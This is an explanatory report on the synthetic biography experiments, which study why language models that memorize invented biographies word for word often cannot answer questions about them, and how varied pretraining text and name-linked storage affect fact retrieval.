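# Why language models can memorize facts they cannot retrieve: the synthetic biography experiments

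## Reciting a sentence and answering a question about it

Much of a language model's usefulness depends on its ability to answer questions using facts from its training text. In the synthetic biography experiments, researchers study this ability by inventing a population of people, writing a short biography of each, training a small model on the biographies and then asking it questions about the people. They found that a model can reproduce every biography word for word and still get nearly every question wrong. Most of this gap disappears when the training text states the same facts in several wordings or orders, or includes questions and answers from the start. Researchers still disagree about why the gap occurs.

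Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, including Anya Briar Forger. Her biography has six sentences, each stating one *attribute* (a recorded property of a person): birth date (October 2, 1996), birth city (Princeton, New Jersey), university, major, employer and city of work. In the simplest version of the experiment, the model is trained on this biography 540 times, always with the same words in the same order. Given the first sentence and then "She spent her early years in", it continues with Princeton. When asked "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", it will very probably name the wrong place. This happens even after the model has been trained on the correct answers to the same six questions about 50,000 other people, so an unfamiliar question format cannot be the reason. The model answered 9.7 percent of questions correctly about people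 who, like Anya, had biographies but no questions in its training data.

### How the model learns, and how researchers look inside it

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a name or a city may take several. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

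p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the average of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all positions. *Pretraining* is training from random weights on a large body of text. The basic biography model is small by current standards, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and is pretrained only on biographies.

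The pretraining loss depends only on how well the model predicts each token where it occurs. A model can minimize its loss on Anya's biography by predicting every word of it. The loss doesn't measure whether the model can answer a question about her.

*Fine-tuning* continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in this case questions with their answers. Training on biographies first and questions afterwards is called two-stage training. In mixed training, the model processes both kinds of text from the start. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. If the model then fails on a question, the fact may therefore never have been accessible, or fine-tuning may have erased it, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

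Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits that risk by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For a d × d matrix W, the model uses W + AB, where A is d × r, B is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 768, as in the small biography models, and r = 8, the correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 frozen ones in W. Allen-Zhu and Li tried ranks from 2 to 32 on matrices in the attention layers, which let one position draw on earlier ones, combined with corrections of rank up to 128 on the table that turns tokens into vectors. Test accuracy rose only slightly, so they rejected forgetting as the direct cause of the failure.

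Researchers can also look for a fact inside the model without asking for it. Each layer computes a vector called the *hidden state* at every token position, with 768 entries in the small biography models. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state h. It computes a score for each vocabulary entry as Uh + b, where U and b are learned weights, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

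A *linear probe* replaces that last step with a simple classifier. Researchers freeze the model, collect its hidden states at a chosen position, and train the classifier to predict an attribute such as birth city. (Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes nearly linear because they also allow a tiny correction to the token vectors.) If a probe can read Princeton off the hidden state at the end of Anya's name, before any text about her life, then the name alone is enough for the model to bring up the fact. A probe that succeeds only at the word just before "Princeton" doesn't show this, because the model may have needed the sentences in between. Probe scores also need a baseline, because some attributes are easy to guess. The people are invented, but their employers are real companies, many of them based in New York, and always guessing the most common answer gets the first token of the work city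 right about 15 percent of the time.

### Memorization and extractability

*Memorization* is the ability to reproduce the training text token by token when given its beginning. The usual test gives the model the first part of a training document and compares its continuation with the rest. For example, *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) checks whether the model generates the last 50 tokens exactly. *Extractability* is the ability to answer a question about a stored fact when the question is worded differently from the training text.

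Other groups make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish verbatim from factual memorization. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, use "knowledge" only for information that a model has stored independently of the particular form in which the model encountered it. The term "extractable" can cause confusion because privacy and copyright research often uses it for text that a prompt can make a model reproduce verbatim, which this report calls memorization.

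Extractability without memorization is unsurprising. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it. In the biography experiments, models can instead recite a sentence but fail to answer questions about it. This is harder to reconcile with the everyday idea that anyone who can recite a sentence also knows its content.

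### Why internet text cannot settle the matter

Allen-Zhu and Li point out two ways a model trained on web pages could correctly answer a question about where Abraham Lincoln was born. It may have learned the fact from a biography of Lincoln and applied it to the question. Or it may be reciting the answer from training text that contained the same question or a similar one. Researchers call the second possibility data contamination.

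The share of test questions that appear in training text varies widely between tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of internet text and looked for items from 24 widely used tests. They found non-trivial overlap for 12, and most of the matched questions appeared next to their correct answers. Their highest figure, 40 percent for the reading test SQuAD, probably overstates the problem because they searched for the passages in tests of that kind, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found little overlap for most tests. It counted an item as a match if it shared thirteen consecutive words with the training corpus, and fewer than 0.3 percent of items matched for nine of twelve tests.

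Low counts of this kind show only that exact copies are rare. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which relies on a similar check, acknowledges that such checks can miss paraphrases. Paraphrases matter here because a question about Lincoln's birthplace in slightly different words would teach the answer just as well. Allen-Zhu and Li consider deleting such questions and retraining, but reject the idea because a filter might remove the exact question and leave one about the city where Lincoln grew up, a French version, or an ungrammatical one.

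A web-trained model's wrong answers are no easier to interpret than its right ones. The model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it, or the fact may have appeared only once in its training data, or never. Kirchenbauer and colleagues stress that it is hard to count how often a fact occurs in a large corpus, because the same fact can appear in so many forms.

### Invented people and held-out questions

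Inventing the people removes both uncertainties. No web page mentions Anya Briar Forger, and the researchers know exactly how often and in what words the model has seen each of her attributes. They also draw the attributes independently at random, except for the work city, which follows from the employer, so only the sentence that states her birth city reveals it. A birth date can take 67,200 values, and most other attributes between 100 and 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li count an answer only if it matches the correct one exactly, so a lucky guess is unlikely to count.

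A model pretrained only on biographies has never seen a question, so failing to answer one would prove little. But if the researchers trained it on questions about everyone, a correct answer might again be recitation. They therefore train the model on the biographies of all 100,000 people but on questions about only half of them. The other half are the *held-out people*, and extractability is the model's accuracy on questions about them. The model can learn from the first half what the questions look like and which attribute each one asks for, but it can get the facts about the held-out people only from their biographies.

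Zucchet and colleagues use a test that takes less work and needs no questions. For each person, they hold out some sentence patterns, train the model on the others, and measure how well it predicts the attribute in a held-out pattern. They compare its loss with that of an ideal model that predicts only from how common each value is. For an attribute with 100 equally likely values, this baseline is ln 100, or about 4.6, and a lower loss shows that the model has learned something about particular people. The test rules out recitation, but a new statement differs less from the training text than a question does, so a model could pass it and still fail on extractability as defined above.

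Kirchenbauer and colleagues find the biographies rather formulaic, and had a larger model write realistic news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about invented events. Facts in realistic stories are easier to guess, so they measured accuracy only on questions that a strong model could not answer without the supporting document. Even so, some of their results suggest that their trained models may have relied on the general character of the invented texts rather than on individual facts. The biographies largely avoid this problem because their attributes are random, but they look less like text from the web.

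### Querying models for facts, 2019 to 2021

Before the synthetic biography experiments, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* that a trained model could be treated as a database that people query in plain sentences. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model filled the gap correctly. The strongest model they tried was the larger version of BERT, which learns by restoring blanked-out words. It ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of the facts in their largest collection, which covered 41 kinds of relation. They called such figures a lower bound, since another wording might have worked where theirs failed. Jiang and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* by searching automatically for better wordings and combining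 them, which raised accuracy on the same test from 31.1 to 39.6 percent. Contamination was also a concern because BERT had trained on Wikipedia, and Petroni and colleagues warned that it might be relying on which names and places tend to occur together.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model gives the same answer when a query is reworded, using 328 phrasings of 38 relations. The larger BERT gave the same answer to two phrasings of a query 61.1 percent of the time. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but chose Madagascar when the sentence said that he "is native to" somewhere. It got 48.1 percent of facts right in the original phrasing, 29.5 percent in every phrasing, and 65.7 percent in at least one phrasing. Some of the last figure is luck, because the model had more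 than eight attempts per fact on average and chose from a restricted list of candidates. The gap between the last two figures is still large, so asking whether the model knows a fact is a poorly posed question unless the wording is also specified.

The closest forerunner of the biography experiments is *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), in which Heinzerling and Inui taught a model facts and then tested its recall of them. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 of the form "S died in O", using real people from the Wikidata database, until it completed 98 percent of them correctly. The death statements were a control, since a model that only linked each name to one place would get them wrong. They then reworded the prompts. Adding an ellipsis lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Accuracy fell to 20 percent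 with "S is from O", to 32 percent with a direct question, and to between 3 and 13 percent with the least similar wordings.

Much of this loss was reversible. After further training on 5 to 50 statements in the new wording, the model recalled the rest of the facts in the more similar wordings, and 500 statements were enough to raise recall in the hardest wording to 90 percent. But RoBERTa had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Heinzerling and Inui repeated the procedure with a network of the same design that started from random weights and was trained only on the facts, each in a single sentence pattern. Its recall in the least similar wordings stayed as low as 1 to 4 percent even after 500 examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's model is in much the same position when it has been trained on one fixed biography of Anya Briar Forger.

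## The biography experiment with fixed and with varied text

Allen-Zhu and Li posted the biography experiment in September 2023 and last revised it in July 2024. Its central comparison changes only the pretraining text, keeping the people, model design, amount of pretraining and test questions the same. In one condition, each invented person has one fixed biography. In the other, each has five varied biographies that state the same six facts.

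### The invented people and their biographies

The main dataset, bioS, has 100,000 people. For each person, the researchers drew a first, a middle and a last name from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000 names, and drew again if the full name was already taken. They then drew a birth date between 1900 and 2099, one of 200 American birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. The sixth attribute, the city of work, is the location of the employer's headquarters. The researchers did not check whether these combinations were plausible, so a person may have been born long before their employer was founded, or have a degree unrelated to its business. This does no harm because the models start from random weights and have no prior information about the real companies that the text could contradict.

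To write the biographies, the researchers prepared between 46 and 52 sentence templates for each attribute and picked one at random for each sentence. Anya Briar Forger's fixed biography consists of these six sentences, in this order:

| Attribute | Sentence in the biography | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger? |
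| Birth city | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger? |
| University | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | Which university did Anya Briar Forger study? |
| Major | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | What major did Anya Briar Forger study? |
| Employer | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for? |
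| City of work | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | Where did Anya Briar Forger work? |

Only the first sentence of Anya's biography contains her name. The sentences come in the same order for everyone, but the wording varies from person to person. Carlos Jameson Stokes, for example, "celebrates his birth in" San Francisco. When each person has a single fixed biography, the training data therefore still contains about fifty ways of stating a birthplace, but only one way of stating Anya's.

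The second dataset, bioR, describes the same people in more natural prose, closer to that of web pages. The researchers gave each person's attributes to LLaMA-30B, Meta's 30-billion-parameter language model, and asked for a 50-word biography, repeating the request until the text contained all six attributes. LLaMA also made up details, such as a husband and three children for Nicole Kevin Pratt and an internship with the New York senator Chuck Schumer for Hunter Bennett Kenny. The order of the attributes varies between people, but in the basic version each person still has only one text.

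### Pretraining, fine-tuning and scoring

The researchers trained models of three sizes from random weights. They used 124 million parameters for bioS, 302 million for the harder bioR, and 682 million to test whether a larger model would overcome the failure. All three follow the 12-layer GPT-2 design, with a newer method of representing token positions. A small model built on the Llama design gave similar results.

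Each pretraining sequence consisted of randomly chosen biographies joined to a length of 512 tokens. The smallest model processed 96 sequences at each of 80,000 steps, or about 3.9 billion tokens. A bioS biography averages 73 tokens, so all 100,000 contain 7.3 million, and the model went through them about 540 times. The largest model went through them about 1,350 times.

Fine-tuning then used the six questions and answers for 50,000 people, or 300,000 pairs, and no biographies. The other 50,000 people were held out. Exact-match scoring matters because the beginnings of some answers are easy to guess. A model that always gave the most common first token would get that token right for 37 percent of universities, presumably because so many of their names begin with "University".

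### Results with fixed biographies

The pretrained models memorized the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 percent of the time as they processed a biography. After full fine-tuning, they also gave nearly perfect answers about the 50,000 people in the fine-tuning data. On the held-out people, extractability averaged 9.7 percent for bioS and 10.0 percent for bioR, so the stilted sentences of bioS cannot be the cause of the low extractability.

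Poor fine-tuning might produce this result, so Allen-Zhu and Li tried a range of settings. For full fine-tuning, they tried three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, with two strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They reported the best of these runs. For LoRA, they tried five ranks for the attention layers and five for the token vectors.

LoRA generally did better than full fine-tuning. A large correction to the attention layers added little, while a large correction to the token vectors helped somewhat, which the researchers attributed to the difference between biography text and question text. Held-out accuracy stayed low in every setting. The 9.7 percent figure is the better of two LoRA runs, both with the largest correction to the token vectors. The sweep tested only one kind of later training, on questions and answers about other people,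 so it does not show whether another kind could succeed.

Too little pretraining could also leave a model guessing. Zucchet and colleagues found that models trained on biographies first learn how common each attribute value is, then plateau before learning facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grows almost in proportion to the number of people. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models were well past this stage, since they could already predict each person's attributes in the biographies. The 682-million-parameter model failed on both datasets even after 1,350 passes.

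Limited model capacity is also a poor explanation. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), by another group that reuses bioS, puts the information about each person at about 47.6 bits, excluding the name, or roughly 4.8 million bits for the whole population. Allen-Zhu and Li later estimated that a language model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. On that estimate, the smallest model could hold about 250 million bits, some fifty times what it needed.

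### Why the abstract gives 0 percent

In the abstract of the 2024 conference version, Allen-Zhu and Li report accuracy without variation as 0 percent instead of 9.7. Most of the difference comes from birth dates, which the model got right 33 percent of the time while doing poorly on everything else. If 9.7 percent is the average over six attributes, the other five averaged about 5 percent.

As a baseline for that 5 percent, the table gives the approximate accuracy of a model that has no information about the individual and always gives the most common answer.

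| Attribute | Possible answers | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 0.0015% |
| Birth city | 200 | 0.5% |
| University | 300 | 0.3% |
| Major | 100 | 1% |
| Employer | 263 | 0.4% |
| City of work | depends on employer | 13.7% |

The city of work is easier to guess than the other attributes because many employers are based in New York. Without the birth date, guessing averages 3.2 percent on the remaining five attributes, so the model's 5 percent is less than two points better. Always answering "New York" to the work question could alone account for more than half of the model's score on these five. For these attributes, 0 percent fairly describes how much the model could extract beyond guesswork.

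The model could extract about a third of the birth dates. It scored 33 percent, and guessing would almost never produce the right date. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the position of the birth date, which always comes first after the name. When the model learns to predict "October" in Anya's biography, it has little to go on except her name. By the time it has to predict "Princeton", it has also read her birth date, which nearly identifies her, since on average only 1.5 people share each date. It can therefore learn to predict the city without connecting it to her name. Coming first helped, but the model still got two thirds of the birth dates wrong.

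### Results with varied biographies

For the varied condition, the researchers generated five biographies of each person, choosing new templates and shuffling the sentences each time. In one example, Anya's biography begins with the fact that she "originated from Princeton, NJ" and gives her birth date only in the fifth sentence, using the phrase "came into this world". After pretraining on these texts and the same LoRA fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 96.6 percent of questions about held-out people.

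The number of pretraining steps was the same as before, so the model did not see Anya's facts more often. It saw each of five versions of her biography about 108 times instead of one version about 540 times. Five is a tiny sample, since the templates allow about 13 billion wordings of a single biography, even before shuffling. The model saw each of Anya's facts stated in at most five ways, none of them a question, and this was enough for it to answer questions about her after fine-tuning on questions about other people.

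The comparison also helps rule out other explanations of the 9.7 percent. If exact matching were too strict, or the questions too unlike the biographies, the model pretrained on varied text should have failed as well. The five biographies differ in both wording and order, so the comparison cannot separate their contributions to the gain.

Varied text did not solve the problem for every kind of model. Allen-Zhu and Li changed their GPT-2 model to learn as BERT does, by filling each gap using the text on both sides, and pretrained it for nearly twice as long. It did well on birth dates and majors but struggled with the other attributes, however varied the biographies were. Their explanation is that the other answers usually consist of several related words, which give the model an easier clue than the person's name. For example, it can fill in the city "Bellevue" from the state that follows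 it.

### Conclusions and recommendations

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the pretraining text determines whether a model can retrieve a fact, because it determines whether the model links the fact to the person's name. They claim that if the text is not varied, retrieval fails regardless of later fine-tuning, but their evidence supports this only for the question-and-answer fine-tuning they tried.

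The result seems to conflict with the fact that models such as GPT-3.5 learned from web text and can answer many factual questions. The researchers reply that the web often repeats a fact in different words and orders. The experiment makes this explanation plausible, but it does not measure how often the web repeats any given fact. The researchers also found that models answered questions about people with only one biography much more accurately when the pretraining data included varied biographies of other people, which suggests that a model may not need variation for every fact.

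The paper makes two recommendations to companies that train large models. The first is to rewrite important but rare information before pretraining. A small model can do this, because it needs only to paraphrase the text, not know the facts. According to the paper, simple changes such as shuffling sentences or translating English into French can also help, though it gives no figures for translation. The second recommendation is to include more questions and answers in pretraining, "before it becomes too late". This advice is based on the mixed training runs, in which the model answered most questions about held-out people correctly.

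### Independent replications

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) gives the most direct later support for varying the text. Its models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person and, after fine-tuning, answered questions about single facts almost perfectly. But they stayed at chance on questions that required combining two or three facts.

Zucchet and colleagues also report that models need enough variation in wording to learn facts instead of memorizing sentences. They rebuilt the biography dataset for a smaller model, with 8 layers and about 44 million parameters, and put the person's name in every sentence. Their evidence is less direct because their test uses no questions, although they treat accuracy on it as a stand-in for a fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions.

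The best independent evidence for the failure comes from Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. Their group includes both researchers behind the 2020 forerunner of the biography experiments. They invented 10,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography, with the sentences always in the same order. They started from models that other organizations had pretrained, rather than from random weights. The three models, Llama-3.2, Pythia and Qwen-3, had 2.8 to 4 billion parameters.

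These models trained first on all the biographies and then on questions about 5,000 of the people. They memorized the biographies and learned the answers for those 5,000, but on the other 5,000 they scored more than 38 percentage points below models that had trained on biographies and questions together. The failure can therefore also occur in larger models and in models that have seen questions before. The experiment compares training schedules, so it doesn't test whether varied biographies would have closed the gap.

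*Hubble* (2025) comes closer to the conditions of ordinary pretraining. It trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text that included biographies built from the YAGO knowledge base. Some models saw repeated copies of each biography, and others saw paraphrases written by another language model. When the prompt contained only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases gave personal details more accurately than the one trained on copies. The biography experiment would lead one to expect this, though it surprised the researchers. With an easier prompt that gave more than the name, the model trained on paraphrases was less accurate (89 percent) than the one trained on copies.

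Later papers have reused the biography design more often than they have replicated its result. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) uses it with 200,000 people to study how models lose old knowledge when they learn new tasks. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) builds a mathematical model of training in which several templates state the same fact. Both start from the design, so neither separately confirms the 9.7 and 96.6 percent figures.

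Those two numbers also don't settle the size of the benefit. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of biographical facts disagree about how much paraphrasing helps. It also cites a 70-billion-parameter model that recalled only 62.7 percent of the facts after further pretraining on encyclopedia-style documents, even though the text was elaborately varied.

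## First explanation: the fact must be attached to the person's name

Allen-Zhu and Li trace the failure to the words the model uses as a key to look up a fact. A question about Anya Briar Forger's employer contains only one key, her name. In her fixed biography, the sentence about her employer comes after her birth date, birth city, university and major, which together identify her as surely as her name does. If the model learned to predict "Meta Platforms" from those details, it can recite the biography perfectly and still be unable to retrieve her employer from her name. On this view, varied text works because it leaves the name as the only key that is present every time.

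### How well the other attributes identify a person

With 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, there are 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people. If N people fall at random into K equally likely combinations of attributes, each person shares a combination with (N − 1)/K others on average. The probability that no one else shares it is about e^(−N/K).

| Attributes read so far | Possible combinations | Other people who match, on average | People with no match |
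|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Birth date, birth city | 13.4 million | 0.007 | 99.3% |
| Birth date, birth city, university | 4 billion | 0.00002 | over 99.99% |

The name still helps predict the birth city. A model that ignored names and learned one city for each birth date would get only about 52 percent of birth cities right. Adding the first name, one of 400, would bring this close to 100 percent, so even here the model doesn't need the full name. It needs no part of the name to predict the university or the attributes that follow it.

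Training doesn't push the model towards the name either. The loss at the word "Meta" is equally low whichever part of the preceding text the model uses to predict it. The weight updates shrink along with the loss, so once the model reliably predicts the employer from the date and the city, further training does almost nothing to teach it a second link from the name.

Shuffling the sentences changes this. When the employer sentence opens one of Anya's biographies, only her name and a few template words come before it, so the model can lower its loss on the employer only by linking it to her name. With five shuffled biographies per person, the employer comes first at least once for about 60 percent of people (1 − (5/6)⁵). For the rest, different attributes come before the employer in different versions, and the name is the only identifying information that precedes it in all of them.

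### Probing along the biography

If this explanation is right, the employer should be missing from the model's hidden state through most of a fixed biography but present from the start of a varied one. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a position probe. They ran whole biographies through the pretrained model and looked for each attribute at six tokens, the ones just before each attribute is first mentioned. In Anya's fixed biography, the first is the "on" in "was born on" and the fifth is the "at" in "had a professional role at".

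At each place, Allen-Zhu and Li took the last layer's hidden state h and trained a classifier to pick the attribute's value from the scores Wh + b. W has one row for each possible value, so 263 rows for the employer. Six places and six attributes give 36 tasks. They kept the pretrained weights frozen but added a trainable rank-2 correction to the table of token vectors. The correction has about 102,000 trainable numbers, compared with 124 million frozen ones. A rank-4 correction gave much the same results. They trained the probes on half of the people. Since there are more possible birth dates than people in that half, they probed only the month of birth.

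The table gives the probe's accuracy on the first token of each attribute. "One sentence early" means the token just before the previous attribute.

| Attribute | Guessing | Fixed biography, one sentence early | Fixed biography, just before the attribute | Five varied biographies, before any attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 8.3% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Birth city | 2.5% | 5.9% | 100% | 100% |
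| University | 37.0% | 37.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Major | 4.0% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Employer | 1.5% | 2.4% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| City of work | 14.8% | 69.1% | 100% | 99.8% |

With fixed text, a probe for the employer does about as well as guessing until the word directly before the employer, where it becomes almost perfect. The probe for the city of work scores 69.1 percent at that word because the model is about to predict the employer, whose headquarters determines the city. The score is therefore not evidence that the model attached the city to the name early. With varied text, the probe finds all six attributes before any of them appear in the text.

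### Probing the name alone

A weakness of the position probe is that the hidden state it reads reflects more than the name. Even at the first position, the model has already processed "was born on", and Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that a probe for the birth date could improve after such phrases.

Shuffling the sentences can also inflate the probe's scores. When each person had one biography with the sentences in random order, the probe at the first position found the employer for 21.4 percent of people and the birth city for 19.2 percent, both higher than with fixed order. But a sixth of the people now have the employer sentence first, and for them the first position is the word just before the employer. If the probe were always right for that sixth and guessed for the others, it would score about 18 and 19 percent. Most of the gain over fixed order therefore comes from the shuffling, and this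 model correctly answered only 4.4 percent of questions about held-out people.

The name probe avoids both problems. Its input is only a person's full name between a start marker and an end marker. Allen-Zhu and Li read the last layer's hidden state at the end marker and trained a linear classifier on it for each attribute. They allowed a larger, rank-16 correction to the token vectors because a bare name differs more from the pretraining text than a biography does. Raising the rank to 64 did not help further. A high score means that the attribute is bound to the name, because the hidden state encodes the attribute when the model sees only the name.

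They compare the name probe's accuracy with question accuracy for each version of the training text and report that the two correlate closely. Fine-tuning could teach the model to answer questions about an attribute when the name probe found it, and mostly failed when the probe did not. The pattern also held for people with a single biography. When the pretraining data included varied biographies of other people, question accuracy rose for these people too, and the probes found their attributes closer to their names. The model seems to have learned a general way of storing attributes under names and applied it to people whose own text did not require it.

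### Attributes that always follow another

Allen-Zhu and Li also built a dataset that keeps only some of the competing keys in place. They grouped the six sentences into three pairs (birth date before birth city, university before major, and employer before city of work). They shuffled the pairs but not the sentences within them, and wrote two biographies of each person with newly drawn wording. An attribute can therefore follow many subsets of the other five, so they scored the probe on each attribute separately for each subset.

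The second attribute of a pair was much easier to predict once the first had appeared. Using five biographies per person weakened this dependence but did not remove it. The explanation predicts this pattern, because every biography of Anya gives her birth date before her birth city, so the model can still use the date to predict the city even when the wording varies.

The university and the major are a harder test, since the university is a poor key. About 333 people share each university, and the researchers drew the two attributes independently, so the university alone carries no information about the major. It can help only if the model combines it with something else, most likely the name. The key to Anya's major would then be her name together with MIT, and a question that contains only her name would not match it. This is an inference from the design, but it suggests that competing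 keys may merge with the name instead of replacing it.

The city of work is the extreme case, because the employer determines it completely. A model can learn where 263 companies have their headquarters instead of learning 100,000 separate links between people and cities. In the synthetic biographies, question accuracy was lowest for this attribute, and Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by saying that the model linked the city to the company rather than the person.

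The position probe shows the same thing. In one version of the text, each person had five differently worded biographies with the full name in every sentence, but the sentences always came in the same order. At the first position, the probe found the birth city, university, major and employer for at least 98 percent of people, but the work city for only 58.8 percent. Just before the employer's name, it found the employer every time and the work city 72 percent of the time, so the hidden state there did not always encode the work city even though the employer determines it. Shuffling the sentences, which sometimes put the work city before the employer, raised the first-position score for the work city to 99.8 percent.

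### A model that reads in both directions

A GPT-style model predicts each word from only the words before it, so sentence order matters a lot. Allen-Zhu and Li's BERT-like model, GBERT, uses the text on both sides but still did well only on birth dates and majors.

During GBERT's training, each word has a 15 percent chance of being selected. Of the selected words, 80 percent become a gap, 10 percent become a random word and 10 percent stay the same, and the model has to recover the originals. When "Bellevue" is missing, the state next to it is therefore intact about 86 percent of the time. The link between a city and its state is a strong clue for everyone born there, while a link from a name to a city helps with only one person. Most majors are single words, and the day, month and year of a birth date are independent of one another, so the model has no such clue for either.

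The researchers made the test easier for GBERT by ending each question with one gap per answer token, which revealed the answer's length. Training on biographies and questions together improved the results only slightly. As with the GPT-style models, accuracy on the questions closely matched that of the name probe.

GBERT's results support the claim that a fact needs a link from the name, but they don't fit as well with the idea that a model stops using the name whenever other attributes also identify the person. When GBERT restores a missing major, it can usually see most of the other five attributes, which together identify the person almost perfectly. If that were enough to stop the model from using the name, GBERT should have failed on majors and birth dates too. So it must also matter how directly a clue predicts the missing word.

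### How larger models recall a fact

The explanation matters more because there is good evidence that models trained on ordinary text depend on the name to recall facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, they collected about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. They then switched off parts of the computation and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

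The process begins at the last token of the name, where the model has first read the whole name. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, add information about the subject there. To measure this, Geva and colleagues took the 50 vocabulary entries that scored highest for the hidden state and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. For "Iron Man" the list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut the share by about 88 percent, while cancelling the attention layers instead cut it by less than 30 percent.

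Higher attention layers then carry the requested attribute to the end of the prompt. When the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the name in these layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent. For 68.2 percent of prompts, the update from at least one attention layer ranked the answer first. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the name, so attention has to pick it out from many other associations.

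In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the model reads the name before the request. Whatever it looks up at the name cannot depend on the request, so the name has to bring up many attributes at once. The name probe detects this kind of storage in models trained on varied biographies. The match isn't exact, because the biography questions mention the attribute first and the name last, which would allow a more selective lookup.

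Later work describes the first step, in which the pieces of a name become one representation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that early layers build such representations for subjects like Beats Music. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in the early layers of Llama models, the last token of a name or long word loses information about the individual tokens, which suggests that a representation of the whole has replaced them. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the full process with Michael Jordan. Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", feed-forward layers combine the two and look up basketball, and attention passes the result to the end of the sentence.

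Some of the evidence for this step may not apply to names. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) showed that attention brings in a signal from the earlier pieces of a word and a feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece. But it tested only words that also exist as single tokens, so it does not show whether proper names work the same way.

The layers involved also differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They added noise to the subject's token vectors until recall suffered, then restored one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. However, severing those attention layers barely changed the result, and the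 researchers needed a stronger intervention to confirm the layers' role. They looked mainly at the last token of the name in every model, so the study is evidence about which layers matter at that position, not about whether another position could serve the same function.

Later evidence supports the claim that late attention layers read out the fact. *Beyond Importance* (2026) swapped the output of a late attention layer between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, which has the same 12-layer design as the basic biography model. The swap's effect was five times smaller when both prompts were about the same subject, but hardly changed when they asked for the same relation, as expected if the layer retrieves information about the subject.

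Two studies have intervened on this step in models trained on invented biographies. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, further trained four models on biographies that gave 1,000 people two conflicting universities or employers. Replacing the output of a single late attention layer switched the model from one stored answer to the other in up to 24 percent of cases for the GPT-2 model and up to 73 percent for the Llama model. The interventions worked less well on conflicts between real facts.

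In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on data about 1,000 people with five biographies each. They trained a second network to rewrite the hidden state as a list of features, with one feature reserved for each of the six attributes. Switching from one reserved feature to another changed the answer to the corresponding attribute in 94.8 percent of cases. The model can therefore handle the choice of attribute separately from the person. The researchers caution that the one-to-one features came from their training method and may not reflect how the model organizes information by itself.

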